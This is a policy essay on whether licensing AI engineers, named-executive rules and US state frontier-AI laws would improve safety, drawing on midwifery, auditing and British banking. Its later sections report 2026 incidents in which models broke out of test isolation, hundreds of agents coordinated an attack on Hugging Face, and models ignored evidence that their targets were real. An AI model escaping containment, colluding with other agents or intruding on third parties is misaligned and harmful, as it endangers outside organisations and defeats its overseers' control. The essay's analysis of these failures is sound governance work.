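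Ontario does discipline firms, but several of those on PEO's public list carry the engineer's name. Fining an engineer and his one-person company punishes the same person twice, and provides little evidence of how the regulator would treat a company with thousands of employees and a large legal department.

A permit like British Columbia's would let an inspector find out who at an AI company has the authority to delay a release and whether that person has ever used it. The rule on independent review could require someone outside the project to check the tests for dangerous capabilities. But the company writes its own management plan, and the plan could be weak even if the company follows it fully.

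### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for companies that build frontier AI. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. California and New York require identical frameworks and reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

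| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Extra duties | None of those listed here | File a disclosure statement | File a disclosure statement and pay for a yearly independent audit |
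| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

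The details for California come from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), those for Illinois from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and those for New York from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. All three laws also protect whistleblowers or leave existing protections in place.

New York is still building the organisation to enforce its RAISE Act. The state's new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). In November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

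The Illinois audit has no equivalent in the other two states. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The audit report must assess whether the company has designated senior staff to carry out its framework and given them enough power to do it. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results, and the company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

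The auditor's signature is somewhat like an engineer's seal, but the auditor certifies only whether the company complied with the law and its own framework. A company with an unsafe model could pass the audit if its framework set a low standard.

All three laws do apply to catastrophic-risk decisions. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. But the company sets its own thresholds for danger, and if its framework lets the chief executive approve a model that has failed a test, the release may be legal, though the company would have to publish that rule. Supporters argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so quickly. That seems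 sensible as a start, but publishing a weak framework prevents nothing unless customers, investors or lawmakers react to it.

From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. This resembles model licensing, but the statement mostly contains names, addresses and owners. The company must also name three contacts, though only the main one is expected to answer official inquiries. The state will not learn from the statement who approved the model. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

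The larger penalties are also modest for these companies. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that counts as "large", and $3 million is 0.6 per cent. An executive who expected a month's delay to cost more than the fine might decide to violate the framework and pay. Bad publicity and private lawsuits could cost the company more, although neither the New York nor the Illinois law gives injured people a new right to sue.

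The computing threshold may also leave out dangerous models, because a company that finds a more efficient way to train could build a very capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's legislature acknowledged a related problem, writing that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027. A licence for engineers would avoid the threshold problem if, like Ontario's, it depended on the kind of work and the danger to the public.

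### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI.

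The companies agreed to four layers of checks. First, each company would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and stop them from breaking into other computer systems. An internal team would then test whether these controls worked, and an outside auditor would test them again. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors would receive reports from all of these groups and make sure the company fixed the problems.

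The agreement goes further than the state laws in some ways. The external auditor would examine whether the controls work, not only whether the company followed its framework. The board committee would also bring warnings to people with power over the budget. But the agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start, and its text allows for governments to turn the measures into law later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also considered it largely a positive step, but one that left important questions open. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce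 the danger.

Two more voluntary agreements followed within ten weeks. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a French declaration in which they promised ways to shut models down, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In December, several companies accepted ten principles drafted by a British foundation (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Companies may be willing to sign such documents partly because breaking them carries no legal penalty.

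### How Britain holds bankers responsible

The United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime ties a company's duties to named executives. It began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The regime was a response to a parliamentary commission, which found after the 2008 financial crisis that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

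A regulator must approve a bank's senior managers before they start work. The bank files a statement of what each manager is responsible for, and keeps a map that shows how their duties fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened, but it has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. An early version of the law would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped this requirement.

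The regime's most useful case for AI concerns TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. British regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. Four months later, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found he had not done enough to make sure the system's supplier was ready. An AI executive who accepted a vague assurance that a model was safe could face a similar charge.

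The regulators can use the regime against the head of a very large company. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague.

Such penalties have been rare, and the TSB case took five years. Defenders say the regime works mainly by making managers more careful, because they know in advance what they will have to answer for. Most firms surveyed for a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority said behaviour had improved, but firms have good reason to say this to their regulator. Many also complained about the paperwork, and in July 2025 the government proposed to reduce it.

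An AI version could require a company to name the executives responsible for testing, security and the final decision to release a model. These executives would not need an engineering degree, so the rules could cover a chief executive who is not a licensed engineer. But British regulators have power over bankers partly because a bank cannot operate without permission. None of the three American states requires an AI company to get such permission, so a law would need to provide another way to remove an executive.

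### What a personal licence would add

Licensing individuals would help most with the documents that companies use to make decisions. The California, Illinois and New York laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive might rely on a careless safety report when announcing that a model is safe. The company might escape a penalty if it was reasonable to trust the report, but a regulator could still discipline the engineer who wrote it.

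A disciplinary record would also follow the engineer to the next employer. A company that pays a fine can keep the same people in the same jobs, and if they leave, their new employer may never learn what they did.

Combined with the state laws, a licence could also give engineers more power. A company could write in its framework that it will not release a model until a licensed engineer has signed the risk report. Executives can normally waive such a rule, but under SB 53 a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty. The company could change the framework, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The rule would be much stronger if a legislature required it in every framework.

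A personal licence would have less effect on budgets and deadlines. An engineer could refuse to sign off after two weeks of testing, but could not make the company fund eight weeks. A regulator could require that only if it had power over the company or over the executive who set the schedule.

### When junior staff take the blame

Suppose the head of testing asks for eight weeks and an executive gives her two. She finds nothing alarming and writes that the model is safe to release. Someone then uses the model to attack a hospital's computers. If engineers need a licence and executives do not, she is the only person the engineering regulator can punish. Her report was careless, but the executive had made careful work impossible. He keeps his job and can say that he relied on the professional whose name is on the report.

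The result is not much better if she reports honestly that two weeks were too short to reach a conclusion, because the executive might release the model anyway. She has then done her duty, and the company may not have broken the law either if its framework does not require more testing. The engineering regulator has nobody to discipline, even though the decision was dangerous.

Licensing is therefore most likely to shift blame downwards when the person who signs has no control over the time, money or staff the work needs. There was some sign of this in the Mount Polley dam cases, where the regulator interrupted only the most junior engineer's work. Naming executives does not entirely solve the problem, because a company can give a dangerous responsibility to one of its weaker executives. In the TSB case, the regulators fined the head of technology but not the chief executive.

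The law could make this less likely by requiring the signer to be senior enough to delay a release, and to record how much testing time they asked for and how much they got. It could also require an executive who went ahead against the signer's advice to give signed, written reasons. A regulator could then compare the two documents to see who made the decision. These records would also help the executive if the signer had never asked for more time.

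Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that junior staff already take the blame in unlicensed companies, where an executive can dismiss them without a hearing. A licensed engineer could at least tell an independent panel about the two-week deadline. But the panel could do little with that information unless someone also had the power to penalise the company or the executive.

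## Whether licensing improves safety: evidence from other professions

Researchers have tried to measure how much harm licensing prevents by comparing places or periods with and without it, or with strict and loose rules. This can't be worked out from a regulator's record of penalties. Early American midwifery laws appear to have saved lives. Stricter rules for home-improvement workers were associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction. Studies of auditors who were required to sign their work in their own names have produced conflicting results.

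### Midwives

At the start of the twentieth century, midwives attended about half of American births, but only eight states required them to hold a licence. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states introduced this requirement, in different years. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used these dates to estimate how many deaths licensing prevented. They compared the change in mothers' death rates in states that introduced a licence with the change over the same years in states that did not. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of improvements that happened everywhere at once.

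The study found that making the licence compulsory reduced maternal deaths by about 7 to 8 per cent. In the simplest version of its model, a state's maternal death rate falls by 7.3 per cent (a coefficient of −0.076 on the natural logarithm of the rate). Another version gives about 44 fewer deaths per 100,000 births, compared with an average of 648.

Midwives attended only about 40 per cent of births before the First World War, so the effect on their own patients must have been larger. If licensing did not change that share, and midwives' patients were otherwise as likely to die as other mothers, deaths among those patients fell by about 18 per cent (7.3 ÷ 40).

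A state that introduced a licence might have improved other health services at the same time. But death rates had not started to fall faster before the laws took effect. The laws also did not reduce deaths from tetanus or from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, which should have fallen if medical care in general had become cleaner.

Some of these licences were easy to get. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and set no exam. California, Washington and Wisconsin required both an exam and a diploma from a midwifery school. Even the least demanding laws were associated with a fall of about 5 per cent in deaths. Laws that required a diploma seem to have reduced deaths more, but the difference could be due to chance. Much of the instruction was about keeping clean, interfering as little as possible and calling a doctor when something went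 wrong.

Enforcement probably mattered too. Deaths fell by about 9 per cent in urban areas, where officials were reportedly stricter. The estimated fall in rural areas was less than 4 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

The study cannot separate the effect of training midwives from that of excluding bad ones or threatening the rest with punishment. A government can also set rules without requiring a licence. More than twenty years before it licensed midwives in 1935, North Carolina made them wash their hands before touching a patient.

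Doctors are a less encouraging example, because a licence offers little protection if a dangerous practice is normal in the profession. Most states licensed doctors by 1900, yet studies from the period found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors may have handled more of the difficult births, but they also used forceps when they should not have and carried infections from other patients.

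### Stricter rules for licensed work

Studies that compare strict licensing rules with looser ones have generally found less benefit. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) found that US Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better dental health than other recruits, although the rules seem to have made basic treatment more expensive. Later studies found no measurable benefit to infants from laws that stopped nurse practitioners from prescribing certain drugs or required nurse midwives to work under a doctor.

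*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a large American website where people hire workers for home improvements. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, in hundreds of job categories, according to JLC's *Research*. The researchers used differences in when the website displayed a worker's licence to test whether displaying it attracted customers. Displaying a licence mattered much less than reviews and prices.

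In a 2020 version of the paper, Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing. Where licensing was stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers did not leave better reviews and were no more likely to use the website again.

However, customer satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. A customer knows whether an electrician was punctual and polite, but may not discover for years that the wiring is dangerous. The results are strong evidence that stricter licensing did not improve the service customers could see, but much weaker evidence about whether it prevented fires.

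The midwifery laws are in one way the closest comparison, because they introduced a first licence and AI engineers do not yet need one. A first licence can exclude people who know almost nothing, whereas making an existing licence stricter only affects people who have already met some standard. But frontier AI companies already choose their engineers carefully, so a basic test would probably exclude few of those engineers.

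### Auditors who have to give their names

When an accounting firm audits a company, it puts a senior accountant, the engagement partner, in charge. Since 2009, British partners have had to sign the audit report personally. Like an engineer's seal, the signature connects a team's work to one named professional.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British audits before and after the signature requirement, using companies in the United States and other European countries as a control group. They found that audits improved and became more expensive. One of their measures was abnormal accruals, the part of a company's profit that depends on accounting estimates and looks unusual for such a company. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating the profit. In Britain they fell by 0.041 relative to the control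 group. Researchers normally express this measure as a share of the company's assets.

The Netherlands also began requiring audit engagement partners to sign their reports personally, but *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial change in audit quality.

A weaker rule took effect in the United States in January 2017. Partners still sign only the firm's name, and the firm discloses the partner's name on a separate form, which may appear up to 35 days after the audit report. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audits improved and fees rose in the first year. But it compared audits with those of the year before, so other changes during that time could explain the result.

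Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, tried to rule this out with two control groups. One consisted of companies that had already named their partners at annual meetings, and the other of companies that had received their audit reports shortly before the rule took effect. Eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no significant change. The ninth suggested that companies had become quicker to recognise bad news in their accounts. Fees rose by about 4 per cent relative to companies that had already named their partners, but did not change significantly relative to the other group.

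With companies that had already named their partners as the control group, the plausible range for the change in abnormal accruals ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Even the largest fall in that range is less than half the British figure, so the study probably did not miss an effect that large through lack of data.

*Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (2021) covers a longer period, up to three years after the American rule, but does not settle the question. It found some improvement and higher costs in American data, but no significant effect with British companies as a control group. It also found that companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first year. This could mean that audits got worse, or that auditors became more willing to challenge mistakes.

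The results may differ because signing a report feels more serious than being named on a form. The American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, first proposed requiring a signature, arguing that "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable. Accounting firms objected, partly because they feared lawsuits against individual partners, and the board settled for the form. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Dutch partners signed personally and their audits did not noticeably improve.

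American partners also faced more personal legal risk before the rule, because their regulator could already punish them individually and investors could sue. Britain does not allow class actions, in which many investors sue together, so a personal signature may have added more pressure there. AI engineers probably face less personal legal risk than American auditors, so a signature might change their behaviour more. But AI engineers have few settled standards, whereas auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules.

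### What licensing costs

Licensing laws apply to nearly 30 per cent of American workers, according to NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses*. Licence holders earn 11 to 18 per cent more than similar workers without a licence, according to research cited by Anderson and colleagues, presumably because licensing limits how many people can do the work. For an engineer who would otherwise earn $300,000, that would mean an extra $33,000 to $54,000 a year.

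A company that can afford to train a frontier model could easily pay this cost, but a university or a small organisation that tests other people's models might not be able to. Requiring such organisations to have licensed staff could weaken some of the outsiders who look for dangers the companies have missed.

Higher prices can also push people towards a worse substitute. A mother who could not afford a licensed midwife might have asked an untrained neighbour for help. Anderson and colleagues had no records of untrained helpers, so they could not check directly whether this happened. The number of professional midwives seems to have risen after the laws, by about 12 for every 100,000 women of childbearing age, compared with an average of 74. This increase could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a shortage.

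Licensing can be especially hard on people who trained abroad, because they must prove that an unfamiliar qualification is good enough. In a 1907 survey of 500 midwives in New York City, 96 per cent were born abroad and 30 per cent could not speak English. Anderson and colleagues found no significant change in the number of foreign-born midwives after licensing, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of a third.

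Many AI engineers would have a similar problem even if they trained locally. People enter AI from mathematics, physics and computer science as well as engineering, so a regulator like Ontario's would have to judge many of their qualifications one by one. The 2019 review found Ontario's regulator weak at licensing. A long wait would matter more in AI than in bridge design because an applicant's knowledge could be out of date before they were licensed.

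Existing professionals may also use licensing rules to keep out competitors. American doctors blamed midwives for childbed fever, an infection that caused about half of deaths related to childbirth, despite evidence that trained midwives had better results. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery. Others accepted licensing, and in several states a board of medical examiners decided which midwives could practise. Midwives, many of them Black or foreign-born, had little political power to resist. Hall and Horwitz, in *Midwifery Licensing*, argue that laws against independent midwives still raise costs and may make women and infants less safe.

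The midwifery laws may therefore have saved lives even though some of their supporters wanted to weaken a competitor. The same could be true of AI licensing, so the motives of the companies that support it do not settle whether it would work. The detailed rules deserve more suspicion. If applicants needed two years' experience of training frontier models, for example, only a handful of companies could provide it, and those companies would effectively decide who could join the profession.

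### Where a licence is likely to help

None of these studies measures whether licensing engineers makes buildings safer, and an effect from licensing midwives does not prove that licensing engineers had one. American states began licensing engineers in different years, so a researcher could try using Anderson and colleagues' method to compare how often structures failed. This would be difficult because collapses are much rarer than deaths in childbirth were, and governments also introduced building codes and inspections.

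The midwives' results suggest that a licence is most likely to work when someone notices the harm and can connect it to the person responsible, and when that person lacks a skill that a regulator can teach or test. The table applies these conditions to the groups in the studies and to frontier AI.

| | Is the harm visible? | Is one person clearly responsible? | Can a regulator test the relevant skill? | Measured effect |
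|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives, 1900–1940 | Yes, usually within weeks | Usually | Yes | About 7 to 8 per cent fewer deaths among mothers |
| Home-improvement workers | Poor service is, but hidden faults may not be | Usually | Often | Stricter rules brought no better reviews |
| Audit partners | Sometimes, often years later | Partly, as the partner leads a team | Yes, in large part | Better audits in Britain, little or no change elsewhere |
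| Frontier AI engineers | Everyday failures are, but a catastrophic danger may not be | Rarely | For some tasks | None yet |

A licensing board would get less feedback about the most serious AI risks than about ordinary failures. If a model deletes a customer's files, the customer will notice and the company can look for the cause. But a model that could help someone start a pandemic may seem safe until a person with that intention uses it, and even then investigators may not discover that the model helped.

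Responsibility is also harder to trace. A midwife usually attended a birth alone, but an AI model is the work of hundreds of people, and its behaviour depends on how their decisions interact. A law can name one person as responsible, as the audit rules did, which makes it clear whom to punish. But the mixed results for auditors suggest this may not improve the work much.

The case for licensing is strongest for skills that AI engineers already know how to test. A regulator could examine whether an applicant can isolate a computer from the internet, keep reliable test records and judge how much a series of successful tests proves. It could also teach simple rules about when to stop and ask for help, much as midwives learned when to call a doctor. Such rules might help, since the least demanding midwifery laws seem to have saved lives without requiring a diploma or an exam.

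But health officials already knew that clean hands prevented infection, whereas nobody yet knows which habits reliably prevent an AI catastrophe. A licence could therefore end up testing engineers on whatever leading companies happen to do. If the main danger comes from a deliberate choice to release a model early, making engineers more skilled would not remove it.

If a licence reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by the same proportion as the midwifery laws reduced deaths, a risk of 1 per cent a year would fall to about 0.93 per cent. Licensing could still be worthwhile, given how many lives are at stake, but most of the risk would remain.

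Such an effect would also be almost impossible to measure. A researcher comparing two equal groups would need roughly 2,700 separate deaths in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 7.3 per cent fall in deaths. A regulator could not wait for that many AI catastrophes and would have to count near misses instead, such as a model reaching the internet during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

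Near misses are useful evidence only if people report them honestly. In the early twentieth century, doctors and midwives sometimes recorded deaths from childbed fever as other infections because they feared blame. Anderson and colleagues checked whether deaths attributed to those infections had risen after licensing and found that they had not. To make a similar check, an AI regulator would need records that companies could not edit.

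## Would a licence have changed recent decisions at AI companies?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies later paused or delayed some work. By November, many of their employees doubted that the strongest unreleased models were safe to sell.

If Ontario's rules had applied to the engineers at both companies, an engineer found guilty would have faced a fine of up to $5,000, a suspension of up to two years or the loss of the licence. Cases at Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO) took an average of 634 days in 2025. At that pace, a complaint made on the day either matter became public would reach a disciplinary panel in 2028 at the earliest.

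| | Who decided? | Was a written standard broken? | Who could have complained? | Earliest hearing at PEO's average pace | Would a licence have changed the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Staff at Anthropic and its testing partner | None made public | Staff, and later the victims | April 2028 | Probably |
| OpenAI's tests and the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI, which has named no individual | OpenAI's own policies, according to California | Hugging Face and OpenAI's staff | April 2028 | Partly |
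| Pauses and delays | Company leaders | None alleged | Staff who wanted to stop sooner or for longer | May 2028 | Probably not |
| Unreleased models that staff think unsafe | Company leaders, who are still debating it | None alleged | Staff | August 2028 | Only if engineers could block the decision |

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic hires outside firms to build some of its hacking tests, in which a model tries to break into a made-up company and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests built by the firm Irregular. Claude had internet access during these tests, although its instructions stated that it did not, and it got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic attributed the error to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. In August, Anthropic found a fourth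 incident from January.

A disciplinary panel would ask whether a reasonable and prudent engineer would have checked the connection. Anthropic has largely answered this itself, saying that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it added that it had mostly relied on a single layer of defence where it needed several. An expert witness could explain the mistake without having to settle any argument about AI.

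Deciding whom to charge would be harder. Anthropic has not named anyone at either company who was supposed to check the connection, and each company may have thought the other had done it. A rule requiring a licensed engineer to sign off that every hacking test is isolated would have given someone that job. The check would have taken little effort, and no executive had a commercial reason to oppose it.

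The engineer would need to sign before the test, because reviewing a sample of the results afterwards could easily miss the problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and at first found break-ins in six. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations before it published its report. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so they could not have complained about it until Anthropic told them.

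Engineers would have been harder to discipline for the models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had tended to ignore or misread evidence that their targets were real, and had acted recklessly. Its pre-release tests had not revealed anything this serious. A panel could hardly punish an engineer for missing a fault that no established test was designed to detect.

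Licensing might also have made Anthropic less open. The company started searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own break-in, and published the results a week later. It says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which staff can explain mistakes without fear of punishment. Engineers who could lose their licences might want to speak to a lawyer before explaining theirs. Leniency for people who report their own mistakes would help, but the regulator would then punish few engineers in cases like this one, because nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic.

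### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face was much larger. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, and about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

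Hugging Face could therefore have complained, though at first it would not have known whom to name. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and, weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped from the test environment. If California proves this, an engineer who saw those signs and let the tests continue could plausibly be disciplined.

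OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An engineer could use the same point to defend against part of a negligence charge. Anthropic says it is standard to run hacking tests without the safeguards that released models have, because the aim is to find out what the model can do. A tribunal that judged engineers by customary practice might accept this, but the custom would not excuse an engineer who ignored evidence of an escape.

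OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework* might not settle the question. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, and an engineer could argue that the models in the July tests had not reached that level.

Bonta told reporters that "the people who create and operate these machines" must accept responsibility (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). But his lawsuit names only two OpenAI entities as defendants, whereas a professional regulator would have started with the individuals. The lawsuit also lists 100 "Does", placeholders that let a plaintiff add others later.

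The lawsuit has other advantages. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If a court counted one violation per incident against each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalty for 80 incidents would be $400,000. The court might count far more violations, for example if it decided that OpenAI had misled many customers. It could also make OpenAI give up profits and change how it tests models, which a panel that disciplines individuals cannot do.

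The outside investigation was also much faster than disciplinary proceedings. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, and METR published their report on 26 August, 44 days after the period they examined. However, they studied how the agents behaved rather than who had approved the tests, and OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the report. METR acknowledged that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future when making some decisions about the draft.

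A regulator with legal powers would not depend on companies inviting it back. But California also has legal powers, and it says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents. Ontario's duty to co-operate applies to each engineer personally, so some engineers might answer questions their employer would rather avoid.

### The pauses and delays

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for greater caution: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. For the latest models it intended to release, OpenAI had introduced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

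Anthropic said a few days earlier that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did stop some riskier training for several weeks, as well as outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Before the summer, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

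OpenAI's August measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI's safety case had assumed agents could not do this, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped the run and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

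A regulator would have nobody to punish for pausing, so it could only ask whether someone should have paused earlier or for longer. Company leaders made that decision. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. An engineer who thought two weeks was too short could have complained, but a disciplinary panel would have had no accepted standard for how long a pause should last. At PEO's average speed, the case would have taken about 45 times as long as the pause.

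The September failure is a better candidate for discipline. If a licensed engineer had signed the claim that the model could not reach the internet, a panel could have asked how the engineer tested that claim, though its being false would not alone prove negligence. Having to sign might also have led the engineer to insist on more testing before the run began.

Both companies took these steps without a licensing law, which suggests that executives will sometimes slow down when the danger is obvious. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them commercial reasons to avoid another scandal. Supporters of licensing can reply that OpenAI's two pauses came after break-ins or escapes, while licensing would require an engineer's signature beforehand.

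### The models that staff think are unsafe

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

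OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. Anonymous sources cannot show how common these fears are, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

A licence would have placed these employees under Ontario's duty to correct or report a danger. Keeping quiet or only telling a journalist would not have been enough for an employee who sincerely thought a model was too dangerous to use. The regulator might have received many reports before the model's release.

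The regulator would have had trouble building a misconduct case. An executive who has not yet decided anything has not committed misconduct, and the engineers who built the model may have worked carefully throughout. If two competent engineers disagree about whether the company should use the model, the regulator cannot discipline one of them just for being more optimistic.

### Negligence and strategy

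Discipline works best when an expert can name something a careful engineer would have done regardless of the company's plans, such as checking that a test computer is offline or stopping a test at the first sign of an escape.

The length of a pause is different, because it depends on how much risk the company will accept and what its leaders expect competitors to do. OpenAI said in its safety policy that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A panel would find it hard to call an engineer negligent for working under a published policy like this, even if the policy made everyone less safe.

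Anthropic distinguishes between a single company putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions and the whole field slowing down, which requires co-operation between companies and governments. Professional discipline can support a company's decision to put safety first when the safer choice is a recognised part of good engineering, but it does little to slow the whole field because an engineer cannot promise what a competitor will do.

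Many decisions involve both strategy and negligence. OpenAI's choice to test powerful models quickly and on a large scale was probably strategic, but if anyone there ignored warning signs, that was negligent. A regulator could punish an engineer for ignoring them, but the company could still keep testing at the same speed.

### What an engineer could expect to lose

Suppose an engineer is tempted to sign for a test environment without checking it. A rough measure of the deterrent is:

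expected penalty = chance of a complaint × chance of discipline × loss to the engineer

For the chance of discipline, PEO's record offers an upper guide. Its Complaints Committee referred 10 of the 93 complaints it decided in 2025, or 10.8 per cent, and a panel may clear some of the engineers it hears about. (A complaint about a serious break-in might have a better chance than the average complaint.)

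The other numbers are assumptions. Suppose the chance that anyone complains is 5 per cent and the engineer earns $1 million a year in salary and shares. A two-year suspension that keeps the engineer out of work would cost them $2 million. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.108 × $2 million, or about $10,800, which is less than three days' pay at 250 working days a year.

| Assumed circumstances | Chance of a complaint | Loss to the engineer | Expected penalty |
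|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year suspension | 5% | $2 million | $10,800 |
| The same, but colleagues or inspectors find half of all offences | 50% | $2 million | $108,000 |
| Loss of ten years' pay | 5% | $10 million | $54,000 |
| Fine only, because the employer finds the engineer an unlicensed job | 5% | $5,000 | $27 |

An expected penalty of $10,800 may be enough to prevent carelessness. If checking the connection takes a day, it costs about $4,000 of the engineer's time, so an engineer who thought about the risk would do the check.

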